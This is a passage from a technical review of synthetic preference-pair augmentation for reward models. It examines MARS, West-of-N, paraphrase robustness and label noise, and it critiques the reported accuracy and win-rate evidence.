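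*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares label noise in human-labelled and AI-labelled datasets more directly. The comparison uses Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a classifier assigns low probability.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2 | people | 3.6% |
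| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% |
| SHP, based on Reddit votes | people | 47.8% |

The high figures for HH-RLHF and SHP probably have more to do with the kind of label than with who supplied it. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, twice the 160,800 training pairs that Yeh and Li count, so they apparently checked each response separately, with "chosen" or "rejected" as its label. But these labels depend on what each response was compared with, so a poor response can be labelled "chosen" and a good one "rejected".

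Even perfect labels would look noisy in this test. If the two responses in every pair vary independently in quality and annotators always choose the better one, a perfect judge who saw only one response at a time would still guess 25% of the labels wrong. The first three datasets in the table avoid this problem because they have a score or severity level for each response. Among these, the human labels have a slightly lower estimated noise rate than the AI labels, but the datasets also differ in their prompts and scales.

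### Wide margins on pairs that divide people

A reward model can give a clear pair a narrow margin because it lacks the knowledge to tell the responses apart, but reward models also give wide margins to pairs that people disagree about. *Diverging Preferences* measured this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each dataset, the researchers trained reward models from Llama 3 8B, tested them on 500 held-out pairs, and recorded the predicted probability that the higher-scored response was the preferred one.

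On MultiPref pairs where nobody opposed the majority's choice, the average probability was 79%. Where most annotators had called a tie, it was still 66%. The researchers also tested Skywork, a 27-billion-parameter reward model, which gave 84% and 76%. Training the smaller model on every individual vote, instead of the majority's choice, lowered its figures to 67% and 58% and narrowed the gap between them from 13 percentage points to 9.

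*Diverging Preferences* concludes that reward models treat pairs that divide annotators much like pairs they agree on. In a model trained to predict combined HelpSteer2 ratings, the average gap between the two responses' scores was 1.57 where annotators agreed, 1.34 where some strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, and 0.86 for ties. These gaps give some indication of how close a pair is, but a developer who relied on them would miss many of the pairs that divide people most, such as the lamp pair in the Moon example.

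### A measurement that would tell the causes apart

Fresh human labels could separate close pairs, wrong labels and gaps in what the model has learned. Researchers would need to:

1. Score pairs that the reward model has not trained on.
2. Draw the same number of pairs from each range of margins, from strongly negative to strongly positive.
3. Ask ten new annotators to judge each pair without seeing the original label or the scores.

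| Model margin for the original label | Ten fresh votes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | roughly even | close pair |
| Near zero | at least nine for one response | the model has missed a clear difference |
| Strongly negative | at least nine against the original choice | wrong label |
| Strongly negative | at least nine for the original choice | wrong model |
| Strongly negative | roughly even | close pair and an overconfident model |

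Ten votes are enough to judge fairly reliably whether people agree on which response is better. If people were evenly split, nine or more of the ten votes would go to the same response only 2% of the time, compared with 91% of the time if 95% of people preferred one response.

With two fresh votes per pair, half the disagreement rate estimates the average curvature factor at the latent margin. Researchers could compare this estimate with the average calculated from the model's margins. If the model's average is 0.25 for a group of pairs and the estimate from the votes is 0.10, most of the apparent closeness comes from the model. With 400 pairs in each range, the estimate from the votes would have a margin of error of about 0.025.

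Adding synthetic pairs to the same sample would directly test the assumption behind *MARS*, as long as the same reward model scored both kinds of pair and had not been trained on either.

A first version of the experiment on human-labelled pairs needs no new annotation, because the votes on MultiPref's roughly 10,000 pairs are public. Researchers could train a reward model on half of the pairs, sort the other half by the model's margin, and count how often people disagreed in each range. *Diverging Preferences* works in the opposite order, grouping pairs by their votes and then reporting the margins.

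## How synthetic pairs are made and how hard they turn out to be

Assumption 1 in *MARS* is that every synthetic pair has a margin closer to zero than every human-labelled pair. Its plausibility depends on how developers make the synthetic pairs. Paraphrasing mostly leaves the difference between the two responses unchanged, while sampling many responses and keeping the best and worst widens it. Planting a flaw in one response is meant to create a difference that people can see but models may miss.

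### Model labels on existing pairs

The simplest method keeps both responses and asks a model to choose between them, as in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The latent margin describes how strongly people prefer one response to the other, so replacing the labeller can't make a pair closer. If the model picks the other response, the margin changes sign but not size. Relabelling all of HH-RLHF with GPT-4 would therefore leave the number of close pairs unchanged.

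The labels vary in reliability. *West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) trained models to choose between two responses and tested them on human labels they had not seen. The models matched 72.5% of the labels on summaries of Reddit posts, 66.9% on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and 71.4% on its harmlessness part. People disagree on such pairs, so the models weren't necessarily wrong about the rest.

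### Paraphrases and the margin they inherit

*MARS* rewrites both responses of a seed pair with a paraphrasing model built on T5-base, a small language model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues remove degenerate and very short outputs, but do not describe any check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning.

If rewording preserves the meaning, it also preserves most of what people base their choice on. When both answers in the shadow pair from the Moon example are reworded, one still gives the Earth's shadow as the cause of the phases, so about 95% of careful readers should still prefer the other. The latent margin stays near 3, and the new pair is no closer than the old one.

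Style is an exception, because people also care about length and format. If two responses differ mainly in style, a paraphraser that writes everything the same way could bring them closer together. In the eclipse pair, it might cut the digression that some readers liked, though that pair was already close.

A paraphraser can also make responses worse. *MARS* combines every version of the chosen response with every version of the rejected one, so one paraphrase of each gives three new pairs. Suppose each paraphrase lowers a response's true reward by 0.5.

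| New pair | Latent margin if the seed's is 1 | Latent margin if the seed's is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original chosen, paraphrased rejected | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Both paraphrased | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Paraphrased chosen, original rejected | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The average margin is the same as the seed's in both columns. With the closer seed, however, two of the three new pairs have margins further from zero than the seed's, and one of those two has the wrong label, since only 40% of readers would pick the response marked as chosen. *MARS* adds its paraphrases to the pool it draws seeds from in the next epoch, so it may paraphrase the mislabelled pair too.

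The synthetic pairs could still have smaller margins than the human data as a whole if *MARS* took nearly all its seeds from the closest pairs. Its published settings don't do that. The number of paraphrases for a pair is proportional to

e^(−τ|Δ|), with τ = 0.1

A pair with a model margin of 3 therefore gets 74% as many paraphrases as a pair with a margin of 0. If the seeds' margins were spread evenly between 0 and 3, their plain average would be 1.50, and their average weighted by paraphrases would be 1.43. (Each pair gets only about two paraphrases per epoch, so rounding to whole numbers could sharpen this difference or erase it.)

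### How reward models react to rewording

A paraphrase can leave people's preferences unchanged and still change a reward model's margin between two responses. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters pairs from *RewardBench* (2024), a widely used test of reward models, in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better. One alteration uses Llama-3-70B to paraphrase the prompt and both responses, with instructions to keep the meaning and style. Another deletes one random word from the prompt and one from each response.

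| Reward model | Accuracy on original pairs | After paraphrasing | After deleting a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 90% | 76% | 88% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 91% | 75% | 89% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 85% | 73% | 85% |
| InternLM2-20B | 88% | 80% | 86% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 83% | 68% | 79% |

Fluent rewriting did much more harm than a missing word, possibly because the models had relied on features of the original wording that paraphrasing removed. Llama may also have improved some of the rejected responses, in which case a few of the old labels no longer hold. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of paraphrases by hand, so they can't say how much each factor contributes.

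The lower accuracy might seem to support Assumption 1, since it means that paraphrases are harder for reward models to rank. But the assumption concerns the distance of the margin from zero, which accuracy doesn't determine. Suppose a model's margins follow a bell curve and it ranks 91% of the original pairs correctly. Paraphrasing could lower that to 75% in two ways:

- It could halve the average margin and leave the spread as it was. The average distance from zero would then fall by about 32%.
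- It could leave the average margin alone and add random shifts to individual pairs. To lower accuracy this much, the shifts would have to be large, and the average distance from zero would rise by about 36%.

Random shifts in margin matter most for the seeds with the lowest margins, because a pair that starts at zero can only move away from it. If rewording shifts margins randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5, paraphrases of a seed at zero end up 0.4 from zero on average. Wu and colleagues report large changes in the scores of individual responses, but they don't give average margins before and after paraphrasing.

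To test whether training on paraphrases helps, they also trained three reward models on HelpSteer2's ratings. The first saw only the original responses, the second also saw paraphrases with the same ratings, and the third was penalised for scoring a paraphrase differently from its original. Subtracting the reported drops from the original accuracies gives these approximate accuracies on paraphrased pairs.

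| Part of RewardBench | Originals only | Paraphrases with copied ratings | Penalty for differing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 89% | 90% | 89% |
| Chat Hard | 64% | 61% | 60% |
| Safety | 73% | 77% | 75% |

Training on paraphrases helped most in Safety and made little difference in Chat. In Chat, the model trained with the penalty lost 1.4 points under paraphrasing, against 5.0 for the ordinary model, but mostly because it was less accurate on the original pairs (90.5% against 93.6%). In Chat Hard, which contains conversations with subtle differences, both models trained on paraphrases were less accurate on paraphrased pairs than the ordinary model. Across all the alterations, both models lost less accuracy than the ordinary model, and the penalty raised accuracy on altered Chat Hard pairs from 54.1% to 57.7%.

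### Best-and-worst sampling

West-of-N, short for "best and worst of N", makes pairs that are as clear as possible. Pace and colleagues developed it in five steps:

1. Train a base model on human-labelled pairs to predict which of two responses people prefer.
2. Have the language model write N responses to a new prompt. The main experiments use N = 64.
3. Run a knockout tournament in which the base model compares two responses at a time. The overall winner becomes the chosen response and the overall loser the rejected one.
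4. Optionally, drop the pairs about which the base model is least confident, or whose responses the language model was unlikely to write.
5. Train a new reward model on equal numbers of human-labelled and synthetic pairs.

The gap between the best and worst responses grows with N. If quality is normally distributed and the base model ranks responses perfectly, the average gap in standard deviations is as follows.

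| Responses sampled | Average gap between best and worst |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 2.1 |
| 16 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 4.7 |

An imperfect base model finds less extreme responses. If its scores correlate at 0.5 with true quality, the true gap at N = 64 is about 2.3 standard deviations, still twice the gap between two random responses.

Pace and colleagues also prove that if the base model's preference probabilities are never wrong by more than ε, then for very large N people prefer the chosen response with probability at least 1 − 2ε, or 80% when ε = 0.1. The proof assumes that every prompt has some pair of possible responses on which everybody agrees, which may be false when a capable model answers an easy question well every time. It also assumes that the error limit holds for the responses with the most extreme scores, but searching for the highest score tends to find responses that the base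 model overrates.

Pace and colleagues compared West-of-N with simpler ways of using the same base model on Reddit summaries. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the reward model's top-scoring response out of 64 beat a single ordinary response. A separate model trained on human choices judged each comparison.

| Training data | Accuracy on human labels | Accuracy on high-confidence human labels | Win rate |
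|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9% | 78.0% | 85.2% |
| Plus random pairs labelled by the base model | 70.2% | 76.6% | 85.0% |
| Plus best response against a random one | 69.5% | 76.1% | 87.0% |
| Plus best response against the worst | 72.5% | 79.7% | 90.4% |

Adding random pairs slightly reduced accuracy, probably because the base model had to label close pairs as well as clear ones. Keeping only the extremes raised accuracy by 1.6 points. Across their datasets, the researchers report gains of up to about 2.3 points, similar to or greater than those from adding the same amount of human data.

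These results are hard to explain with the curvature argument. If the base model gives the chosen response a 99% chance of winning, the pair's curvature factor under that model is 0.0099, against 0.25 for an even split, so a developer who followed the argument would give such pairs the lowest priority. But the new reward model doesn't start with the base model's confidence, so the pairs can have small margins early in its training. Their responses also come from the language model whose outputs the reward model will later judge. Pace and colleagues found that this model was orders of magnitude more likely to generate the West-of-N responses than those in the human data, and they credit part of the gain to this closer match.

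Dropping the synthetic pairs with the least confident labels improved the results further. Pace and colleagues contrast this with an earlier summarisation study, in which filtering human-labelled pairs by confidence made the reward model worse. They suggest that close pairs may still be useful when people label them, because a human label on a close pair is a better guide to human preferences than the base model's label. If so, *MARS* is right to value close pairs, but a copied label lacks the fresh human judgement that makes them useful.

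### Why the learned margin grows with N

A reward model trained on best-of-N data can learn very wide margins even for responses that divide people. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out which rewards minimise the Bradley–Terry loss on such data. They start with a simplified version in which the chosen response is the best of N and the rejected one is a separate random draw from the same language model. With unlimited data, the learned reward is

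r(x, y) = log [P_best(y | x) / P_base(y | x)] + c(x)

where P_best is the probability that y comes out as the best of N, P_base is the probability that the language model writes it, and c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. Let F(y) be the share of the model's output that is no better than y. If y is better than y′, the learned margin between them is

N log [F(y) / F(y′)] + a term that stays bounded as N grows

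so it increases in proportion to N. It grows faster if the rejected response is the worst of a separate set of N.

Take one response at the 80th percentile of quality and another at the 50th. If the language model can write a great many different responses, the margins come to:

| N | Rejected response drawn at random | Rejected response is the worst of a separate N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
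| 4 | 1.4 | 4.2 |
| 16 | 7.1 | 20.8 |
| 64 | 29.6 | 87.3 |

People's opinions of the two responses are the same in every row. The learned margin reflects how often each response would win a contest among N responses, so it can't be used to estimate the latent margin.

In practice, both responses come from the same set of N. The analysis assumes that whoever selects them always ranks them correctly, so widening the margin always lowers the loss, and no finite margin is best unless the developer limits the scores. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with such a limit, the learned margins approach those of the simplified versions as N grows.

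Wide margins help because small errors in the scores are less likely to reverse the order. But a large N also means the data mostly pair excellent responses with others, or with terrible ones, and rarely pair two middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues call this a loss of connectivity. In a simulation, a large N gave the best accuracy when there were few pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

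They then ran the experiment on prompts from UltraFeedback, with responses from Llama-3.1-8B and an existing reward model as the judge. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 pairs with N = 2. The gap between large and small N narrowed with larger datasets, but a small N was never clearly better. The judge's ranking defined the correct answer, so none of the labels were wrong. Clear pairs therefore have an advantage in small datasets even without label noise, at least when each pair contains newly written responses.

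For safety data based on PKU-SafeRLHF, accuracy improved when the researchers sampled more low-scoring responses before choosing the best of four, and fell substantially when they sampled more high-scoring ones. They attribute this to the mediocre responses between harmful and acceptable ones, which widen the learned margin where it matters for safety.

### Contrasting prompts

A developer can also prompt a model for one good response and one bad one. Reinforcement learning from contrast distillation (RLCD) labels the response to the positive prompt as chosen and the response to the negative prompt as rejected. For their comparison on Reddit summaries, Pace and colleagues asked the language model PaLM 2 for summaries with opposite qualities, such as "coherent" and "incoherent" or "accurate" and "inaccurate".

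If the model follows both instructions, the latent margin should be wide. But nobody checks whether it does, and a model asked for an incomplete summary in 130 characters may write much the same summary as when asked for a comprehensive one. Such a pair would be close, and its label almost arbitrary. Pace and colleagues describe RLCD's labels as noisy and report smaller gains from RLCD than from West-of-N. They were also training a different model from the one that wrote the RLCD responses, so label noise may not be the only reason.

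### Planted flaws

A developer who plants a flaw in a response has reason to trust the label without asking anyone to vote. This method can produce pairs like the shadow pair, where a fluent answer contains an error that a careful reader would reject. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used it for parts of a benchmark with 1,865 prompts. In all but one section, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model must score the correct one highest.

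In the Focus section, a language model slightly rewrites the user's prompt, and the wrong responses answer the rewritten version, so they can be well written and still miss what the user asked. Malik and colleagues took this method from LLMBar, an earlier benchmark. In the Factuality section, some wrong responses come from models told to make subtle factual errors, while others contain errors that arose naturally. Two language models judge each response, and the researchers keep it only if both agree.

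Two other sections use naturally occurring mistakes. Each prompt in Precise Instruction Following includes a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u", and a program checks which responses meet it. For Math, the researchers compared models' final answers and then checked every example by hand.

| Model | Focus | Factuality | Precise Instruction Following | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 84.6% | 66.3% | 77.6% |
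| LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 96.8% | 87.2% | 54.4% | 72.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.2% | 73.7% | 40.3% | 70.5% |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 90.3% | 74.1% | 41.9% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 80.5% | 75.5% | 61.9% | 89.8% |

Random scoring would get 25%, so these figures aren't directly comparable with pairwise accuracy. A model that fails on a prompt may still rank the correct response above two of the three wrong ones. A score of 66.3% therefore implies a pairwise accuracy between 66% and 89%.

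The planted off-topic answers in Focus were easy for most of these reward models to detect, while responses that broke a simple constraint were much harder. The difficulty of a pair with a planted flaw therefore depends on whether the model has learned to detect that kind of flaw. Newer models may detect some of the flaws that these models missed.

Malik and colleagues don't report how often people agreed on these examples, so the claim that the examples are clear to people rests on how the researchers made them. That inference is safe for wrong answers in Math. In Precise Instruction Following, the program reliably checks the constraint, but someone reading quickly could easily miss a stray "u". The researchers checked the method behind Focus but not every example. In Factuality, keeping only responses on which two models agree probably removes some of the subtlest errors, which makes the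 section easier for models than the raw data would be.

The special section, Ties, contains synthetic responses that are meant to be equally good. "Red" and "green" are both correct when the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow. If readers have no favourite colour, a pair of these answers has a latent margin of zero and no correct label, so Malik and colleagues don't label it. They test whether a reward model scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and whether the gap between the two groups is wider than the spread among the correct answers. Because the gap and the spread come from the same model, they can be compared even though reward scores have no fixed unit. The five models in the table scored between 81.1% and 90.1% on the combined measure.

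Ties shows that developers can make close pairs on purpose, and that training should give the two responses in such a pair similar scores. The usual loss on a labelled pair pushes their scores apart.

### The methods side by side

None of the latent margins in this table come from people's votes. "Measured" means researchers tested the property on pairs of that kind, and "inferred" means it follows from how the method works.

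| Method | Latent margin | Model margin | Reliability of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model labels existing pairs | same size as before (inferred) | depends on the pair (inferred) | matches 67–73% of human labels in three tests (measured) |
| Paraphrasing | about the same as the seed's on average (inferred) | ranking accuracy falls by 8 to 16 points in the models above (measured); distance from zero unknown | no better than the seed's, and worse if a paraphrase changes the meaning (inferred) |
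| Best and worst of N | wide if the base model ranks well (inferred) | wide under the base model, which picks the pairs for that reason (inferred) | rises with N, according to GPT-4 (measured) |
| Contrasting prompts | wide if the model follows both prompts (inferred) | varies (inferred) | noisy, because nobody checks the responses (inferred) |
| Planted flaws | wide for a careful reader (inferred) | ranges from easy to hard, depending on the flaw (measured as accuracy) | high if a person or program checks it (inferred) |

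Pace and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between the responses in human-labelled and synthetic (West-of-N) pairs from the Reddit data, and counted how often its choice matched the label. Agreement on the West-of-N pairs rose with N and eventually exceeded agreement on human-labelled pairs, even those with high-confidence labels. By this measure, the synthetic pairs were clearer, the reverse of Assumption 1. However, agreement doesn't measure the margin between two responses, and GPT-4's choices may differ from people's.

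*RewardBench* allows a looser comparison, because it scores the same reward models on Chat Hard and on Prior Sets, a section taken from earlier preference data. One model based on Llama 3 8B ranked 65.8% of Chat Hard pairs and 74.6% of Prior Sets pairs correctly. Another, based on Mistral 7B, ranked 50.7% and 74.3% correctly. Pairs built to be difficult can be harder for a model than ordinary preference data. But *RewardBench* doesn't divide its sections by whether people or models made the pairs, and it gives Prior Sets half weight partly because of noise.

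Comparing the margins of seed pairs with those of their paraphrases under the same reward model would directly test Assumption 1 for paraphrases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't report this comparison, but *MARS* already calculates the margins. At the start of each epoch, it scores every pair in the growing dataset, including the paraphrases from earlier epochs. The model has already trained on all of those pairs by then, so a fair test would also need to score new paraphrases before training on them.

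## Experiments that add synthetic pairs

If close synthetic pairs are especially useful, adding them should produce a better reward model than adding the same number of clear ones. *MARS* nearly tests this by comparing its margin-based rule with two other ways of adding pairs. But with the published settings, the rule spreads its paraphrases almost evenly over close and clear pairs, so the comparison is a weak test of whether close pairs help more.

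### The MARS algorithm

Training starts with a set of labelled pairs and a reward model that ranks them at close to chance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then repeat five steps in every epoch:

1. The current reward model scores both responses in every pair, which gives each pair i a model margin Δᵢ.
2. Each pair receives a share of the epoch's paraphrase budget B according to the formula below.
3. A paraphrasing model writes n⁺ new versions of the pair's chosen response and n⁻ new versions of its rejected one.
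4. Every version of the chosen response is matched with every version of the rejected one. Leaving out the original pair, this gives (n⁺ + 1)(n⁻ + 1) − 1 new pairs, all with the seed's label.
5. The new pairs join the dataset, and the reward model trains on all of it.

paraphrases for pair i = B × exp(−τ|Δᵢ|) / Σⱼ exp(−τ|Δⱼ|)

The number τ controls how the paraphrase budget is divided among pairs. At τ = 0, every pair gets the same number of paraphrases, and as τ increases, more of them go to pairs with margins near zero.

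The experiments use 1,000 training pairs from each dataset, a budget of 2,000 paraphrases per epoch and τ = 0.1. Paraphrasing each response once would increase the dataset from 1,000 pairs to 4,000 in the first epoch.

### Accuracy

Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3-base, a small language model, on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and the helpful part of HH-RLHF. They compared *MARS* with training on the original pairs alone, with uniform augmentation (the same number of paraphrases for every pair) and with West-of-N, which adds the best and worst of many sampled responses. They report that *MARS* had the highest pairwise accuracy on all three datasets.

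They also divided the average margin on the test pairs by the standard deviation of those margins. This ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so it can be compared fairly between separately trained models. The table is based on the assumption that the bars in each chart follow the order of the methods in its caption.

| Result | No augmentation | Uniform augmentation and West-of-N, lower value first | MARS |
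|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback | 69.3% | 79.3% and 80.7% | 81.3% |
| Ratio on UltraFeedback | 0.640 | 0.931 and 0.957 | 0.952 |
| Ratio on PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.245 | 0.239 and 0.240 | 0.304 |
| Ratio on HH-RLHF | 0.171 | 0.099 and 0.162 | 0.181 |

On UltraFeedback, all three methods of adding pairs raised accuracy by at least 10 points, including West-of-N, which chooses pairs to be as clear as possible. *MARS* gained 12.0 points, only 0.6 more than the next-best method, and its ratio was slightly lower than the best. Most of the improvement therefore did not come from targeting low margins.

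Part of the gain from adding synthetic pairs may come from more training. At the same batch size, a model that sees 4,000 pairs in an epoch makes about four times as many updates as one that sees 1,000. With so few original pairs and a low learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁶), the model without augmentation may have learned much less from those pairs than it could have with more updates.

The best evidence for the margin-based rule comes from PKU-SafeRLHF, where *MARS* reached 66% accuracy and the other three methods reached between 60% and 62%.

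HH-RLHF is the most relevant of the three datasets to the question of human labels, because it is the only one in which people picked every preferred response. *MARS* raised the ratio there from 0.171 to 0.181, while the other two methods lowered it. If the margins follow a bell curve, both values correspond to an accuracy of about 57%. The conversion is rough (for *MARS* on PKU-SafeRLHF it gives 62% instead of 66%), but a change of 0.01 is small by any conversion.

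### Win rates and their uncertainty

To test whether more accurate reward models lead to better answers, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the reward models to train two language models with about a billion parameters each, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3.2-1B. A third language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then compared their answers. The researchers randomised the order of the two answers to limit the effect of any bias towards the first one.

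| Language model | Dataset | MARS against West-of-N | MARS against uniform augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | HH-RLHF | 52:48 | 51:49 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 54:46 | 58:42 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | UltraFeedback | 55:45 | 51:49 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | HH-RLHF | 62:38 | 52:48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | PKU-SafeRLHF | 52:48 | 53:47 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | UltraFeedback | 54:46 | 52:48 |

*MARS* won all twelve comparisons, with average win rates of 54.8% against West-of-N and 52.8% against uniform augmentation. The comparison with uniform augmentation is more relevant because that method also uses paraphrases and differs mainly in how it distributes them. On HH-RLHF, the win rates against uniform augmentation were only 51% and 52%.

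The table doesn't give the number of comparisons, so it is unclear how much these small differences mean. For a 95% confidence interval to exclude an even split, a result of 62:38 needs about 70 comparisons, 52:48 needs about 2,400 and 51:49 needs about 9,600. The judge could also declare ties, and the table doesn't show how they were counted.

The appendix describes repeated rounds of judging with different prompts and random seeds, with results to be reported as a mean and standard deviation across rounds. The table omits the standard deviations, which would in any case measure variation from the choice of prompts and the judging, but not from randomness in training the reward model.

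Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the same random seeds for every method, and argue that the differences must therefore come from the methods. But matching seeds doesn't remove chance, because the same seed produces different batches and updates when the training data differ. To measure how much results vary by chance, researchers have to train each method several times with different seeds.

Twelve wins out of twelve are also weaker evidence than they seem. If each comparison were an independent coin flip, twelve wins would happen by chance once in 4,096 attempts. However, the *MARS* reward model appears in four comparisons on each dataset, so one lucky training run could improve its results in all four. If only the three datasets are independent, winning on all three would happen by chance once in eight attempts.

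The table also has no comparison with a language model trained using a reward model that was itself trained without synthetic pairs. The win rates show that *MARS* did better than two other ways of adding synthetic pairs, but not whether adding them improved the answers.

### How strongly MARS favours close pairs

According to the appendix, pairs with small margins receive more paraphrases and high-confidence pairs receive "little or no augmentation". The published value of τ doesn't produce so large a difference. If half the pairs have a margin of 0 and half have a margin of 3, those with a margin of 0 get 2.3 paraphrases each and the others get 1.7.

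The difference is smaller still with real margins. For their curvature check on HH-RLHF, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported the margin's average distance from zero in each fifth of the pairs. These averages can be used to calculate how a budget of two paraphrases per pair would be divided.

| Fifth of the pairs | Average distance of the margin from zero | Paraphrases per pair at τ = 0.1 | Paraphrases per pair at τ = 1 |
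|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to zero | 0.10 | 2.19 | 3.74 |
| Second | 0.37 | 2.13 | 2.85 |
| Third | 0.72 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
| Fourth | 1.29 | 1.94 | 1.14 |
| Furthest from zero | 2.74 | 1.68 | 0.27 |

At τ = 0.1, the closest fifth gets 22% of the budget, compared with 20% under uniform augmentation. Setting τ to 0.1 instead of augmenting uniformly moves less than 4% of all paraphrases to a different fifth. Setting τ to 1 would come much closer to the description in the appendix.

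These margins come from a larger DeBERTa model than the one *MARS* trains, and margins can grow during training. But they would have to become very wide to affect the number of paraphrases much. At τ = 0.1, a pair's margin must reach 6.9, a predicted preference of 99.9%, before it gets half as many paraphrases as a pair with a margin of zero. In the first epoch, when the model ranks pairs with close to chance accuracy, its margins hardly indicate which pairs are hard, whatever the value of τ.

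Rounding could matter more than the formula. If the program rounds to the nearest whole number, pairs in all five fifths of the table get two paraphrases each in the first epoch, the same as under uniform augmentation. By the second epoch, the same budget of 2,000 has to cover about 4,000 pairs, an average of half a paraphrase each. If the margins were distributed as before, rounding would then give one paraphrase to each pair in the three closest fifths and none to the others. This would turn the formula's mild preference into a cut-off, which is a much stronger form of targeting.

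Uneven budgets also create more training data. If paraphrases are split evenly between the two responses in each seed, two paraphrases for each of two seeds produce six new pairs, while four for a single seed produce eight. *MARS* may therefore train on more pairs than uniform augmentation does with the same number of paraphrases, and any advantage from this would come from the quantity of data.

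The formula alone doesn't easily explain the gap on PKU-SafeRLHF. If *MARS* and uniform augmentation distribute their paraphrases in nearly the same way, their accuracy shouldn't differ by four or more points. The cause could be rounding, the number of new pairs or chance, and the published results don't show which.

The averages in the table are also relevant to Assumption 1. The fifth of the human-labelled pairs with margins closest to zero are only 0.10 from zero on average, so γ_org can't be above 0.10 for this sample and this model. The five averages give an estimated average curvature factor of about 0.19 for the human-labelled pairs. Synthetic pairs with margins of exactly zero would have a factor only about 1.3 times as large. Anthropic's agreement figure gave almost the same limit without using a reward model.

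### Pairs that the model confidently gets wrong

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe *MARS* as targeting both ambiguous pairs and the reward model's failures, but its formula uses only the margin's distance from zero, so margins of −3 and +3 are treated the same. A pair that the model confidently misranks therefore gets fewer paraphrases than one it narrowly ranks correctly. The reduction is small at τ = 0.1, but at τ = 1 a pair at −3 would get 5% as many paraphrases as a pair at zero.

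On PKU-SafeRLHF, even the best reward model in the experiment misranked about a third of the test pairs. Some of these pairs will resemble the shadow pair from the Moon example, where training on the label could correct a real fault in the model.

Dropping the absolute value from the formula would produce more paraphrases of the pairs with the most negative margins. But the Fudan study of HH-RLHF suggests that many of these pairs have wrong or contested labels, and paraphrasing would multiply those labels. The absolute value therefore offers some protection, although the paper presents the rule as a way to find informative pairs, not as a filter for bad labels.

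### The revised version

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the revised method, which also uses semantic distance, on several reward models and two outside benchmarks: RewardBench for reward models and AlpacaEval for the answers of the trained language models. In their abstract, they report improvements over existing methods on both benchmarks but give no figures.

The wider tests address one weakness of the first version, which evaluated each reward model only on the dataset that supplied its training pairs. However, they make it harder to attribute gains to the closeness of the pairs. The revised abstract concludes that augmentation works best when margins and semantic structure guide it together, but a gain from this combined method could come from either criterion. Only a comparison with each criterion removed in turn would show what the margins contribute.

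### Methods that do not look for close pairs

Other researchers have reported gains from synthetic data without prioritising pairs with low margins. LENS, the method in *Limited Preference Data?* (2025), creates synthetic pairs by altering embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents responses, rather than by writing new text. A small model maps the embeddings of a labelled pair into a simpler latent space, shifts them slightly and converts them back into embeddings. The reward model then trains on the shifted pair with the original label.

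The paper reports significantly better results on standard benchmarks than text-based augmentation. Its method also generated pairs 18 times faster, using a model 16,000 times smaller. The paper also gives a theoretical guarantee that the shifted pairs approximately preserve the original preference order.

If the shifts change margins at random, they can't bring them closer to zero on average, just as random effects of rewording can't. This method therefore makes pairs harder in the sense of Assumption 1 only if the shifts systematically narrow the margin between the two responses.

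Copied labels are also most likely to stay correct on clear pairs. Random shifts in the margin with a standard deviation of 0.5 reverse the order of about 16% of pairs that start at a margin of 0.5, but fewer than one in 10,000 that start at 2. If true rewards move in a similar way, an approximate guarantee about order is least useful for the close pairs that *MARS* prefers.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses rewritten text to train a prompt decoder, a component that helps score how well the meaning of a response fits its prompt. The researchers trained the decoder on 20,000 examples, on 80,000 examples, and on the 20,000 plus rewrites in various styles. Using four times as many examples did not help as much as adding the rewrites.

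This is evidence that variety helps. The rewrites taught the decoder to recognise the same content in different styles, and nobody selected them for difficulty. It is only indirect evidence for paraphrasing preference pairs, because the rewrites were training data for the decoder, not extra pairs for the reward model. If the same effect occurs in reward models, paraphrases of clear pairs should help as much as paraphrases of close ones.

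Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) on the value of hard examples. In that work, an image generator produces pictures that an image classifier is currently unsure about, and the classifier trains on them.

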